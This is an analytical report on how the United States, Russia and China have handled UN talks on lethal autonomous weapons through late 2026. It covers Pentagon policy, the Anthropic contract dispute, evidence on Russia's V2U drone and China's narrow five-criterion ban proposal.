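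The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. The 2023 version of the directive still appears to be the latest public one, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may have finished an update without publishing it. Just Security had argued that the directive needed tighter definitions, not a wholesale overhaul. An update could satisfy the president's order either by tightening the definitions or by shortening the tests and reviews.

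### From "not the right time" to no

In 2023 the United States objected to a treaty partly because of its timing. A State Department spokesman quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* said that negotiations were likely to fail because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. In 2022 the United States and five allies had proposed a text that would clarify how existing law applies. The spokesman urged states that wanted a treaty to support this text, even if they saw it only as an intermediate step. A listener could reasonably have concluded that the United States might consider binding rules later.

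The Biden administration also offered an alternative outside the UN. In February 2023, in The Hague, it presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding practices that covers all military AI, not only weapons. Governments that endorse it agree to test AI throughout its life, define its tasks clearly and keep a way to shut it down. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November revision dropped this. More than 50 states eventually endorsed the declaration.

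American officials reasonably argued that the declaration should cover more than autonomous weapons. An analysis program that mistakes a hospital for a military base can lead to deaths even if a human pulls the trigger, and a treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover it. But the declaration required very little change from the United States, which was asking others to adopt what it already did. Pentagon officials told Breaking Defense that they had drawn on several of their own policies, including Directive 3000.09. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association objected that any government could endorse the principles, claim to follow them and then violate them without consequences.

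At the March 2026 session, the American delegation proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". It supported the proposal with three arguments that the Lieber Institute article finds in all its interventions. The first is that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, in telling fighters from civilians, weighing the harm to civilians and taking precautions. The second is that fixed standards would handicap the countries that obeyed them against enemies who did not. The third is that commanders, operators and the officials who approve a weapon remain accountable in any case. The right amount of human input also varies. A gun that defends a base against a swarm of drones has seconds to react, while a munition searching a city for a target may have half an hour.

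The point about variation is sound, but the UN draft already allowed for it by asking for "context-appropriate" judgment and control, which could differ between a base and a city. The delegation objected mainly to the word "control". The practical gap doesn't seem large, because several measures in the draft's second tier resemble the Pentagon's existing requirements, including limits on the time and area of an attack and a way to deactivate the weapon. The draft goes further by also limiting the types of target and the number of attacks. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether other governments should have any say in how the United States defines and changes its own rules.

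Before the group's last session in September, the United States formally approached at least six governments through diplomatic channels and asked them to back its position on the draft. Two diplomats told Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters about the approaches, and one saw them as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus. Other diplomats were less encouraged and said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The diplomats were anonymous and had a stake in the outcome, but their accounts fit what followed. The United States did not stop the group from adopting its weakened report, and two months later asked for five more years of work towards a non-binding text.

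*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the American working paper of 4 November that made this request. In the paper, the United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the countries that ratified it. It also argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that because these weapons could reduce the risk to civilians, hampering responsible innovation would go against the convention's humanitarian purpose.

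The last argument has some support. Guided weapons can be more accurate than unguided ones, and automatic defences protect the people behind them. But the claim is only that autonomy *can* reduce harm, which is compatible with a ban on particular uses. Automatic air defences have also made fatal mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet.

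The United States objected in 2023 that a treaty was premature, and in 2026 that it was unnecessary and possibly harmful. It supported the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but joined Russia, Israel and two other states in voting against the mild text of November 2025. It also declined to sign the declaration of a 2026 summit on military AI, though it had signed the previous one.

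### Programs and what their autonomy does

The talks in Geneva are about weapons that choose their own targets. Outsiders can often learn little about targeting from the word "autonomous" in the name of an American program. A drone that flies itself home when jamming cuts its radio link is autonomous in navigation, and so is a group of drones that keep formation while one person directs them all. With terminal guidance, a human still chooses the target and the drone only steers itself into it.

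Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. It was supposed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon planned to spend about $500 million on it in each of two fiscal years, but reportedly had only hundreds of the systems by the August 2025 deadline. The best-known purchase was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator picks the target from a video feed and can call off the attack. Replicator also paid several companies for software that lets large groups of drones coordinate. The Pentagon had trouble buying drones quickly, but Replicator's results don't show that it had begun to let drones choose their own targets.

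The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of US Special Operations Command, took over Replicator's work. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, up from roughly $225 million the year before, and most of the money depended on a separate spending bill. Because this is only a request, and any organization would find it difficult to grow that fast, the figure is better evidence of the administration's priorities than of what the group will own in 2028. Another program, Drone Dominance, set aside about $1 billion in late 2025 to buy tens of thousands of small attack drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Most such drones are cheap, and a pilot steers them by video until they hit something.

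The clearest written statement of intent is an AI strategy memo that Hegseth signed in January 2026. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes its instruction to keep "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. The memo describes future AI agents that help with everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it. An agent could carry out many of those steps and still wait for an officer to approve the strike, but the phrase doesn't specify whether it would have to.

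On 30 September 2026, less than four weeks after the UN group adopted its report, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He also promised career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo followed on 30 November, nine days after the Review Conference ended. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command working by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this type needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

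A government that expected to accept tight limits on autonomous weapons within a few years would be unlikely to create headquarters, careers and supply chains that are hard to undo. However, the command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", and drones that humans steer could meet both aims. The public evidence for a huge expansion in unmanned weapons is strong, but there is much less evidence that it includes weapons that choose their own targets, partly because the Pentagon discloses so little. This secrecy also weakens the US case in Geneva, since other governments can't examine the record that supposedly shows autonomy protecting civilians.

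### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon had to negotiate with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2025 worth up to $200 million. It was then the only company whose frontier models the Pentagon allowed on its classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, which ruled out both exceptions, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop them.

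Anthropic refused, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". According to Varella, he added that the oversight needed to protect soldiers and civilians did not yet exist. These objections would no longer apply if the models and the oversight became good enough.

The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, or in illegal surveillance, and that it objected to a private company deciding what the military may do. In its view, the law and the chain of command already set the limits, and officers who answer to elected leaders should apply them. It also worried that a company could disable or alter an AI system that American forces depend on, and the June memorandum later ordered that no company be able to do so. A commander has good reason to want that assurance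 during an operation. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else, and the government went further than that.

On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hours later, according to press reports that Hiebert cites, American forces relied on Anthropic's model Claude to assess intelligence and plan strikes in Iran. That use probably fell outside Directive 3000.09, because military staff used the model for advice and it was not part of a weapon.

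OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The reported wording bars its AI from running autonomous weapons by itself wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, and American diplomats were telling the UN group that existing law does not require human control. If they are right, and the judgment the directive requires does not amount to control, the clause might never apply. OpenAI has said the agreement refers to law and policy as they stood at signing, so loosening the directive later would not automatically loosen the contract.

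The company relied more on a technical limit. It provides its models only through the cloud, and its head of national security argued that they therefore cannot be built into a weapon, which would need to run them on board. This restriction is more definite than the clause, and a drone that has lost its radio link could not use the models. But it would not prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets and sending them to drones that are still connected.

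Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and the order to agencies. Hoodline (2026) still reported that ruling as the state of the case in June. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether the government may punish a company for such limits. The June memorandum gave officials another route by directing agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

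The episode is useful evidence because the Pentagon gave something up to avoid Anthropic's clause. If it had no plans for fully autonomous weapons, it could have kept the clause at no immediate loss. Instead, it began removing a model it was using in a war and fought the company in court. Its conduct could mean that it wants to keep the option of such weapons, or that it cares mainly about the precedent of a vendor setting terms. In Geneva, too, the United States was refusing to let an outsider set a limit that it said it already observed.

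### How much the American position excludes

The first of the four questions for reading a statement is what it rules out. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" rules out a little, because a weapon that nobody had tested, or that operated without any limit on time or area, would fail the directive's conditions. But no category of weapon or target is off limits, and officials decide case by case what is appropriate. The second question, whether the rule applies to anything the country has or is buying, has no public answer. Reviewers may have rejected or changed weapons, but the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive (DefenseScoop, 2026).

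The executive branch could easily reverse the policy. The deputy secretary can waive the review, the secretary can rewrite the policy, and the president has already ordered a rewrite. Congress could make this harder by putting the rules into law. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but its approval isn't binding. Outsiders can read the directive, which is more than many countries offer, but they can't check how it is applied because they can't see the decisions made under it.

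Given these answers, foreign governments have little reason to rely on the assurance about human judgment. It has more force inside the Pentagon, where a program manager who skips the review is disobeying an order.

The match between US policy and US weapons programs is weak evidence of restraint, because nearly any conduct would be consistent with the policy's standard of appropriate judgment. If the Army fielded a munition that searches a town for armed men, officials could say that the commander exercised appropriate judgment by studying the town before launch. If the Army canceled the munition as too unreliable, they could say that appropriate judgment required it. The United States could still be the most consistent of the major powers, since it says it wants no treaty and builds what a treaty might restrict.

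The objection doesn't apply to the refusal of a treaty. That position implies that Washington will keep investing and keep voting no, which could have turned out false. It also has a diplomatic downside, because the United States has had to vote alongside Russia and against most of its European allies. Some of the reluctance may be a bargaining tactic, since Washington asked for five years and accepted a mandate that reports back in two. But a country that was only bargaining would have little reason to found a new military command at the same time, so other governments can largely treat the refusal as sincere.

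In 2023, US officials said it was "not the right time" to negotiate. That phrase should be read with care. Anyone who took it as a promise to negotiate later has been disappointed, though the officials may have meant it that way. A different administration took office in January 2025, and nothing its predecessor had said in Geneva obliged it to continue.

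## Russia

Some of the best public evidence of an autonomous weapon in combat comes from the wreckage of the V2U, a Russian drone. Ukrainian engineers have taken recovered V2Us apart, so outsiders know more about the insides of this weapon than about those of most American ones.

### The V2U

The V2U is a small propeller-driven loitering munition that launches from a catapult and carries a warhead of about three kilograms. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Ukraine's military intelligence directorate first spotted it at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known combat use was in February 2025. By mid-May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, said Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

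Inside the drone, the Ukrainians found a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software in flight. They also found a drive that could hold pictures of the terrain, which the drone probably compares with its camera's view to navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. The directorate said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the drone runs a version of YOLO, a freely available program that detects objects in images. This equipment makes an autonomous attack possible, but a drone could also use the same computer only to navigate.

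The lack of a communication link in later V2U drones is stronger evidence. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained a modem for mobile phone networks, which let a pilot steer by video. According to CSIS, those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. After launch, nobody could send these later drones a target, approve their attacks or call them off.

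The evidence from the drone's behaviour is weaker. Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven V2Us formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. He thought the drones recognized one another by the colours painted on their wings. CSIS says the group abandoned a planned mission after it detected the crowd. But people on the ground could hardly have known what the planned mission was, and V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so a pilot may have directed the attack. Long War Journal suggests that if the software chose the targets, it either mistook civilian targets for military ones or treated civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because Ukrainian troops often drive them.

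CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, although parts of its study omit the word "likely". If the recovered drones are typical, the later V2Us almost certainly attack without a link to an operator. This doesn't show that they choose their targets, because a crew could load the image and location of one building and send the drone there, as armies have long done with cruise missiles. Paragraph 25 of the UN text would exclude such an attack. Given the recognition software, it is more likely than not that some V2Us pick targets themselves, but nobody has shown this for a particular strike.

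Nearly all the hardware evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicizing both attacks on civilians and the Western chips in Russian weapons. Some analysts read the evidence differently from CSIS. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator, for example to identify a target, but it predates the discovery of the V2Us without modems. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) calls Russia's systems semi-autonomous and says commanders still make the final decision to attack, but it doesn't discuss the V2U.

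### The wider drone program

Russia uses other drones in much larger numbers, and people choose their targets. The best known is the Lancet, a loitering munition that costs about $50,000. Typically a reconnaissance drone finds a target, staff at a ground station select it, and the Lancet receives the coordinates and images. One operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which takes over in the final approach. The Molniya, a drone made of foam and plywood, originally cost about $300. Its operator locks on to a target, and if jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps following that object by its contrast and movement, without identifying it. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, against roughly 400 for the Lancet.

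Company claims do not reliably show what Russia has fielded. The drone maker Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, including one in which an aircraft would command up to ten smaller drones. CSIS found no evidence that the company had fielded any such system, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. Nobody outside Russia seems to know for certain which company makes the V2U.

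A draft government strategy calls for Russia to produce about 130,000 unmanned aircraft a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035. The totals include civilian aircraft, so they are a poor guide to weapons production, but the research priorities include swarm control, autonomous navigation and computer vision. In 2025 Russia set up a separate military branch for unmanned systems, and President Vladimir Putin ordered planners to build the next ten-year armament program around advanced technology, especially AI. The program is secret. A draft law on AI from March 2026 would exempt defence and security uses from its rules.

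Russia also has a military policy on AI, a 2022 "concept" on how its armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Russia cited the concept as evidence that its forces take humanitarian law seriously, but gave only the title and year. The Lieber Institute describes it as internal guidelines for human accountability. The text doesn't appear to be public, so other governments can't tell whether it requires tests, approvals or limits like those in the Pentagon's directive.

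### Existing law and national control

Russia's position on the law has changed little. In a 2021 paper to the group of experts, it said that existing rules were sufficient and that humanitarian law did not need to be adapted to autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel make a similar argument against binding rules, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

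In a 2024 submission, Russia calls human control an important constraint, but says that states should choose its forms and can ensure it "by means other than direct control". The means it accepts include limits on targets, time and area, which also appear in the UN draft, as well as operator training, reliable components and supervision of the factory. On this view, a drone that nobody can contact after launch could still count as under human control if engineers had tested it well.

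The 2024 submission is more demanding in one sentence, which says that the control system of an autonomous weapon should allow a human operator or an "upper-level control system" to intervene and, if necessary, deactivate the weapon. The 2025 submission extends this to all weapons with AI. A V2U with no means of communication seems not to meet this standard, unless Russia counts software on board as the upper-level system. In another paper, in June 2026, Russia listed intervention and deactivation only among "possible methods" of control. Russia may simply have shortened the text, and the paper still refers readers to the 2025 submission for Russia's principles. But the new wording is weaker and, unlike the earlier wording, is compatible with a weapon that nobody can call back.

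Russia also argues that autonomy can improve compliance with the law, because machines aim more accurately and don't make an operator's mistakes. In its 2024 submission, Russia lists an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the human sources of error. Supporters of a treaty would count some of those attitudes as safeguards, because they can lead a soldier to refuse to fire on a family.

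The Lieber Institute article compares the argument that autonomous weapons could be more accurate with evidence from the war in Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians there and injured 3,288 in 2025, and casualties from these drones had risen by 120 per cent in a year. Most of the drones had human pilots, so the figures don't refute the argument, but they suggest that accuracy protects civilians only when the people using a weapon want to spare them. The evidence is awkward for both sides in Geneva, because human control didn't protect these civilians either. Some of the Russian pilots who hunted civilians flew drones that trailed a fibre-optic cable, which gave them complete control until impact.

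### Whether such weapons exist

Russia used to treat autonomous weapons as hypothetical. In 2017 it told the group of experts that the lack of working examples was a central problem for the discussion. The following year, the Russian Federation (2018) distinguished existing highly automated systems from "future LAWS" and said that delegations could for now discuss only what future LAWS might be. In its 2024, 2025 and 2026 submissions, Russia does not repeat the claim that none exist. In the 2024 submission, it calls it "common knowledge" that LAWS can outperform human operators, which seems to imply that some have been built.

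If CSIS is right about the V2U, Russia's old claim that it has no LAWS is no longer true under the UN group's characterization, which depends on what a weapon can do. Russia could still defend the claim under its own definition, however many V2Us it fields. Its 2024 submission defines a LAWS as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that is intended to carry out missions without any involvement of the operator. Ordnance normally means munitions such as bombs, shells and missiles, and a drone that destroys itself on impact is arguably one. The crew that launches it is also arguably involved. Many armies class loitering munitions with missiles, so the exclusion isn't necessarily a trick, but it removes from the discussion the autonomous weapon that Russia is most likely to have used.

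### Agendas, observers and the word "negotiate"

Russia has also expressed its position through procedure. In March 2022, less than two weeks after it invaded Ukraine, it refused to approve the agenda of the group of experts and complained that sanctions and closed airspace kept its specialists away from Geneva. Delegations discussed the weapons informally instead, without the public record that a formal session would have produced.

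In 2024 Russia contested the group's purpose. The CCW parties had told the group to formulate elements of an instrument, but Russia's submission that year called this a "discussion mandate", a narrower reading than the wording supports. The Russian Federation (2024) repeated the phrase in a paper for the annual meeting of the parties. Relations at that meeting were already bad, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that 46 states expressed deep concern about reports that Russia was violating the convention in Ukraine. Russia's position did little to disrupt the talks, since the group held all ten of its formal days in 2024.

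The dispute of November 2026 did more damage. On 12 and 13 November, the annual meetings on two CCW protocols, which cover mines and explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had insisted that observer organizations speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that their whole segment stop if any party complained of a breach. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) identifies the main target as the European Union, an observer since 1995, which has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected, though it shared Russia's opposition to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

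Russia then blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself, and delegations spent the week in informal meetings. A second article, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), describes the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The proposal no longer included any commitment to a binding treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. Its head of delegation had reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

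The United States also opposed a binding mandate, so the conference might have ended much the same way even if Russia had approved the agenda on Monday. But the obstruction used up time and kept the bargaining off camera. It also let Russia resist a treaty for most of the week without having to defend its objections publicly.

### Program, status or distrust

Russia's most obvious motive for opposing new rules is to protect a weapons program. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post investigation, which reported that in September 2026 Russian and American diplomats removed requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable and that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike. A V2U that has no radio and finds its own target could not comply with the verification requirement. But Russia opposed new rules in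 2017 and 2018, years before anyone saw a V2U, though it may have wanted to protect weapons it only hoped to have. A wish to protect drones doesn't explain why it shut down meetings about mines and unexploded shells.

Another possible motive is status. The CCW gives Russia the same veto as the United States and China, and Russian papers repeatedly call the group of experts the best forum. In 2025 Russia objected to talks that left out "the major developers of AI-enabled weapons systems, including the Russian Federation". Its own national AI strategy is more modest, naming the United States and China as the leaders and not presenting Russia as their rival in frontier research. A government that wants to be treated as a great power has a reason to defend its veto even when it has little to protect. It also has a reason to exaggerate its weapons, so its boasts about AI aren't reliable as admissions.

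Russia expresses distrust of Western-backed rules throughout its June 2026 paper. It argues that standards for "responsible" military AI would restrain "undesirable" countries while leaving the countries that wrote them free to act, and it calls the international summits on the subject destructive. The complaint has some basis, since the American declaration of 2023 largely described existing American practice. Russia also has a material reason to worry about Western power over technology, because more than half of the 705 AI-related components that CSIS counted in Russian drones came from companies based in the United States. But distrust of the West is a weak explanation for blocking a treaty that Brazil, Pakistan and a group of African states wanted to negotiate and that the United States opposed.

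Russia's desire to keep its military options open best explains which words it deletes. Distrust and concern for status better explain its attachment to the CCW and its campaign against the European Union. These motives can operate together, and they would be hard to separate unless Russia were offered something that satisfied one but not the others, such as a treaty that it helped to write but that banned the V2U.

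### What Russia's assurances and refusals reveal

Most of Russia's assurances exclude hardly any weapons if each state can decide what human control means and count good manufacturing as control. The exception is the statement that operators or a higher system should be able to intervene and deactivate a weapon. Its meaning is fairly clear, and the V2Us of late 2025, a type of weapon Russia is using, appear to contradict it.

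Russia would face few consequences for breaking such a promise. Its parliament and courts are unlikely to punish the government over a UN submission, and many of the countries that would object have already imposed sanctions. Its armament program is secret, and Russia maintains that humanitarian law doesn't oblige states to publish the results of legal reviews of weapons. The war has nevertheless given outsiders an unusual way to check compliance, because Ukraine collects Russian drones by the thousand and its engineers have no reason to hide a violation. They can determine whether a drone has a radio much more easily than whether a Russian commander limited its targets or its area.

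Russia's refusals are more informative because they are specific. Its rejection of "prohibitions and restrictions" even in a non-binding text shows that it does not want to start work on a list of forbidden weapons. The refusal also damages its relations with countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, whose interests it claims to defend in its papers on AI. Some of the resistance could be bargaining, and Russia has less goodwill to lose because it is already isolated. But it has taken the same position since at least 2018, both when it had few autonomous weapons to show and when it was probably using one. Other governments can reasonably expect it to keep opposing a treaty even if the V2U turns out to be less autonomous than CSIS believes.

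## China

China has said for most of the past decade that it would support a treaty on autonomous weapons, while Russia and the United States reject one. But China defines the weapons it wants to ban so narrowly that a treaty on its terms might not affect anything it builds.

### A ban on use only

On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation told the group of experts of its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban would cover only use, so countries could still develop, build and stockpile the weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. It also wanted to use the contest to explore how such swarms might fight. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the American analyst Elsa Kania (2018)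 compared the two announcements and concluded that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop China from building these weapons.

The contest didn't contradict China's proposal, because a ban on use doesn't restrict research, and drones can fly as a swarm without choosing what to attack. The proposal had a partial precedent in the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which China had named as a model in December 2016. That protocol forbids states to use or transfer such lasers but not to develop or make them. China's proposal was looser, since a ban on use alone would seem to allow exports. Such a ban is also weak in practice, because a country can keep the weapons, train crews for them and break the ban on the first day of a war. Until then, outsiders have no violation to detect.

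China's support for a treaty was less steady than the announcement suggested. In its 2016 paper, China called for a legally binding protocol "to fill the legal gap". In a position paper released a few days before the 2018 announcement, it left out the call for a protocol and asked only for "full consideration" of how general legal norms apply. The 2018 paper also listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, which together describe a machine that kills indiscriminately and nobody can stop.

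The Chinese military's 2011 dictionary had defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A munition that hunts for tanks fits that definition but falls outside the diplomats' definition if its crew can call it back. The dictionary entry suggests that the diplomats could have described the weapons more simply, but it doesn't prove that they were hiding anything, because it was seven years old in 2018 and defines a different term.

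### Five criteria at once

China built the five characteristics into a two-tier proposal in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). Countries would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The proposed ban would apply to weapons with all five characteristics:

- The weapon carries a payload large enough to kill.
- No human intervenes in or controls it during the entire task.
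- Nobody can terminate its operation once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must comply with humanitarian law and always be under human control, and humans must be able to suspend it at any time. The table applies these rules to a loitering munition that searches an area for armoured vehicles and picks which to attack, to the same munition without a radio, and to an imaginary weapon that meets every criterion.

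| Criterion | Munition that its crew can recall | Same munition without a radio | Imaginary weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control | No, the crew can intervene | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate | No | No | Yes |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Permitted | Not banned, but not clearly acceptable | Banned |

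Because the crew can stop the recallable munition, it escapes the ban even if it meets the other four criteria. It also appears to count as acceptable if its use is lawful and a recall button amounts to human control. No person needs to approve its targets. If an enemy jams the radio mid-flight, however, the crew can no longer recall it, and China doesn't say whether it would then still be acceptable.

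The munition without a radio resembles the Russian V2Us that Ukraine recovered in late 2025, if those drones do choose their own targets. China's criteria don't ban it, because it attacks only certain vehicles and its software doesn't evolve. But it can't meet the condition that humans be able to suspend it at any time. China did not explain what should happen to weapons that fall between its two categories. It called for more specific criteria on autonomy and evolution, and said the basic characteristics were "not limited to" the five. If a weapon also had to meet any added criteria to be banned, the ban would be even narrower.

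The hypothetical weapon is already illegal because humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate weapons. Few armies would want it, because their commanders couldn't stop it or predict what it would learn to do, and so it would endanger their own troops.

China justified drawing the line so narrowly by arguing that an attack involves several steps, from observation to action, and that a weapon that is autonomous in some of them need not be indiscriminate. General prohibitions, it said, might therefore undermine "legitimate defense capabilities". This is a fair objection to a ban on drones that only gather intelligence, but most supporters of a treaty want limits on the selection and attack of targets. China also asked the group to distinguish weapons that target people from those that target equipment. It did not propose a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, though such a ban would have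 ruled out a definite class of weapons.

China would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons according to its "national situation", much as Russia wants. China went beyond its 2018 position by asking countries to restrain their research and development, but it set no limit for judging whether they had.

By contrast, paragraph 25 of the UN text of September 2026 covers both versions of the munition. China joined the consensus on that text. It did not have to give up its criteria to do so, because the paragraph is a working characterization of what the talks are about and bans nothing.

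### Waiting for the right conditions

China said in 2024 that it would support a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) takes this to mean after states agree on definitions and scope, and finds that China kept the five-part test unchanged through 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs similarly supported negotiations "when the conditions are mature" in a statement to the General Assembly's First Committee in October 2025.

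Weeks later, on 6 November, China abstained on the resolution that 156 states supported. The text required so little that a government waiting for agreement on definitions could easily have endorsed it. China may have abstained because the resolution encouraged exchanges in New York, while China considers the CCW the most appropriate forum. Even so, abstaining was an odd choice for a state that supports a treaty.

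China's *Working paper* (2025), dated three weeks after the vote, supports the group of experts in "continuing its discussions" and calls for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. It does not mention a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but this is only weak evidence of a change because much of the paper is about mines and the convention in general.

The September 2026 report nearly met China's condition. After more than a decade, the parties had agreed on a characterization, though they still disagreed about what to prohibit. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria said the agreed elements should now become the basis for a negotiating mandate. In a statement of only a few sentences, according to the United Nations transcript, China welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and hoped for "a mutually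 acceptable mandate". The consensus rule already requires every mandate to be mutually acceptable, so the phrase committed China to nothing and left Russia and the United States free to refuse.

On 29 October the First Committee voted on a stronger resolution, which called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China did not vote against the resolution, but these figures do not show whether it voted in favour, abstained or did not vote.

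Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that in November the Guardian listed China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol at the Review Conference. The summary doesn't quote a Chinese delegate, and "willingness" could mean anything from active support to a repeat of the usual condition. The United States said that President Xi Jinping and President Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in meetings that week. If China's position did soften, Russia was already blocking any mandate to negotiate by then, so China never had to show whether it would accept one.

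### What the Chinese military is buying

Chinese descriptions of weapons as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" do not reliably show what the weapons can do. *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) found that such weapons had so far built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that their sophistication was hard to evaluate. Procurement records are now better evidence of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants from them.

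Researchers at CSET examined thousands of requests to suppliers that the PLA published over three years, and described the results in *China's AI Arsenal* (QOSHE, 2026), an article for Foreign Affairs. The PLA is prototyping AI to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. It is also developing drone swarms that identify, track and jointly attack an adversary.

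This is the most direct evidence about autonomy in attack, because the buyer itself describes the targeting function. A buyer asking for bids has less reason to exaggerate than a company looking for sales, although the PLA chooses which requests to publish. But a request doesn't show that a contractor delivered a working system, and "identify and strike" doesn't reveal whether a person has to approve the attack once the target is identified. The CSET researchers say that the PLA is delivering on its ambitions, but they give no contract values, so their findings can't be compared with the Pentagon's $54 billion request.

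Other items in the requests relate more to scale and movement. The PLA wants large quantities of small, cheap drones, which could be piloted by video like most of those in Ukraine. It also wants hardware and software for robotic dogs and humanoid robots. During an exercise in Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese soldiers showed a robotic dog with a rifle on its back, which they steered by remote control. Walking over rough ground takes considerable autonomy, but deciding whom to shoot is a separate function. The uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at the Beijing parade of September 2025 are even weaker evidence of autonomous weapons, because observers can't tell from a display what a vehicle's software does.

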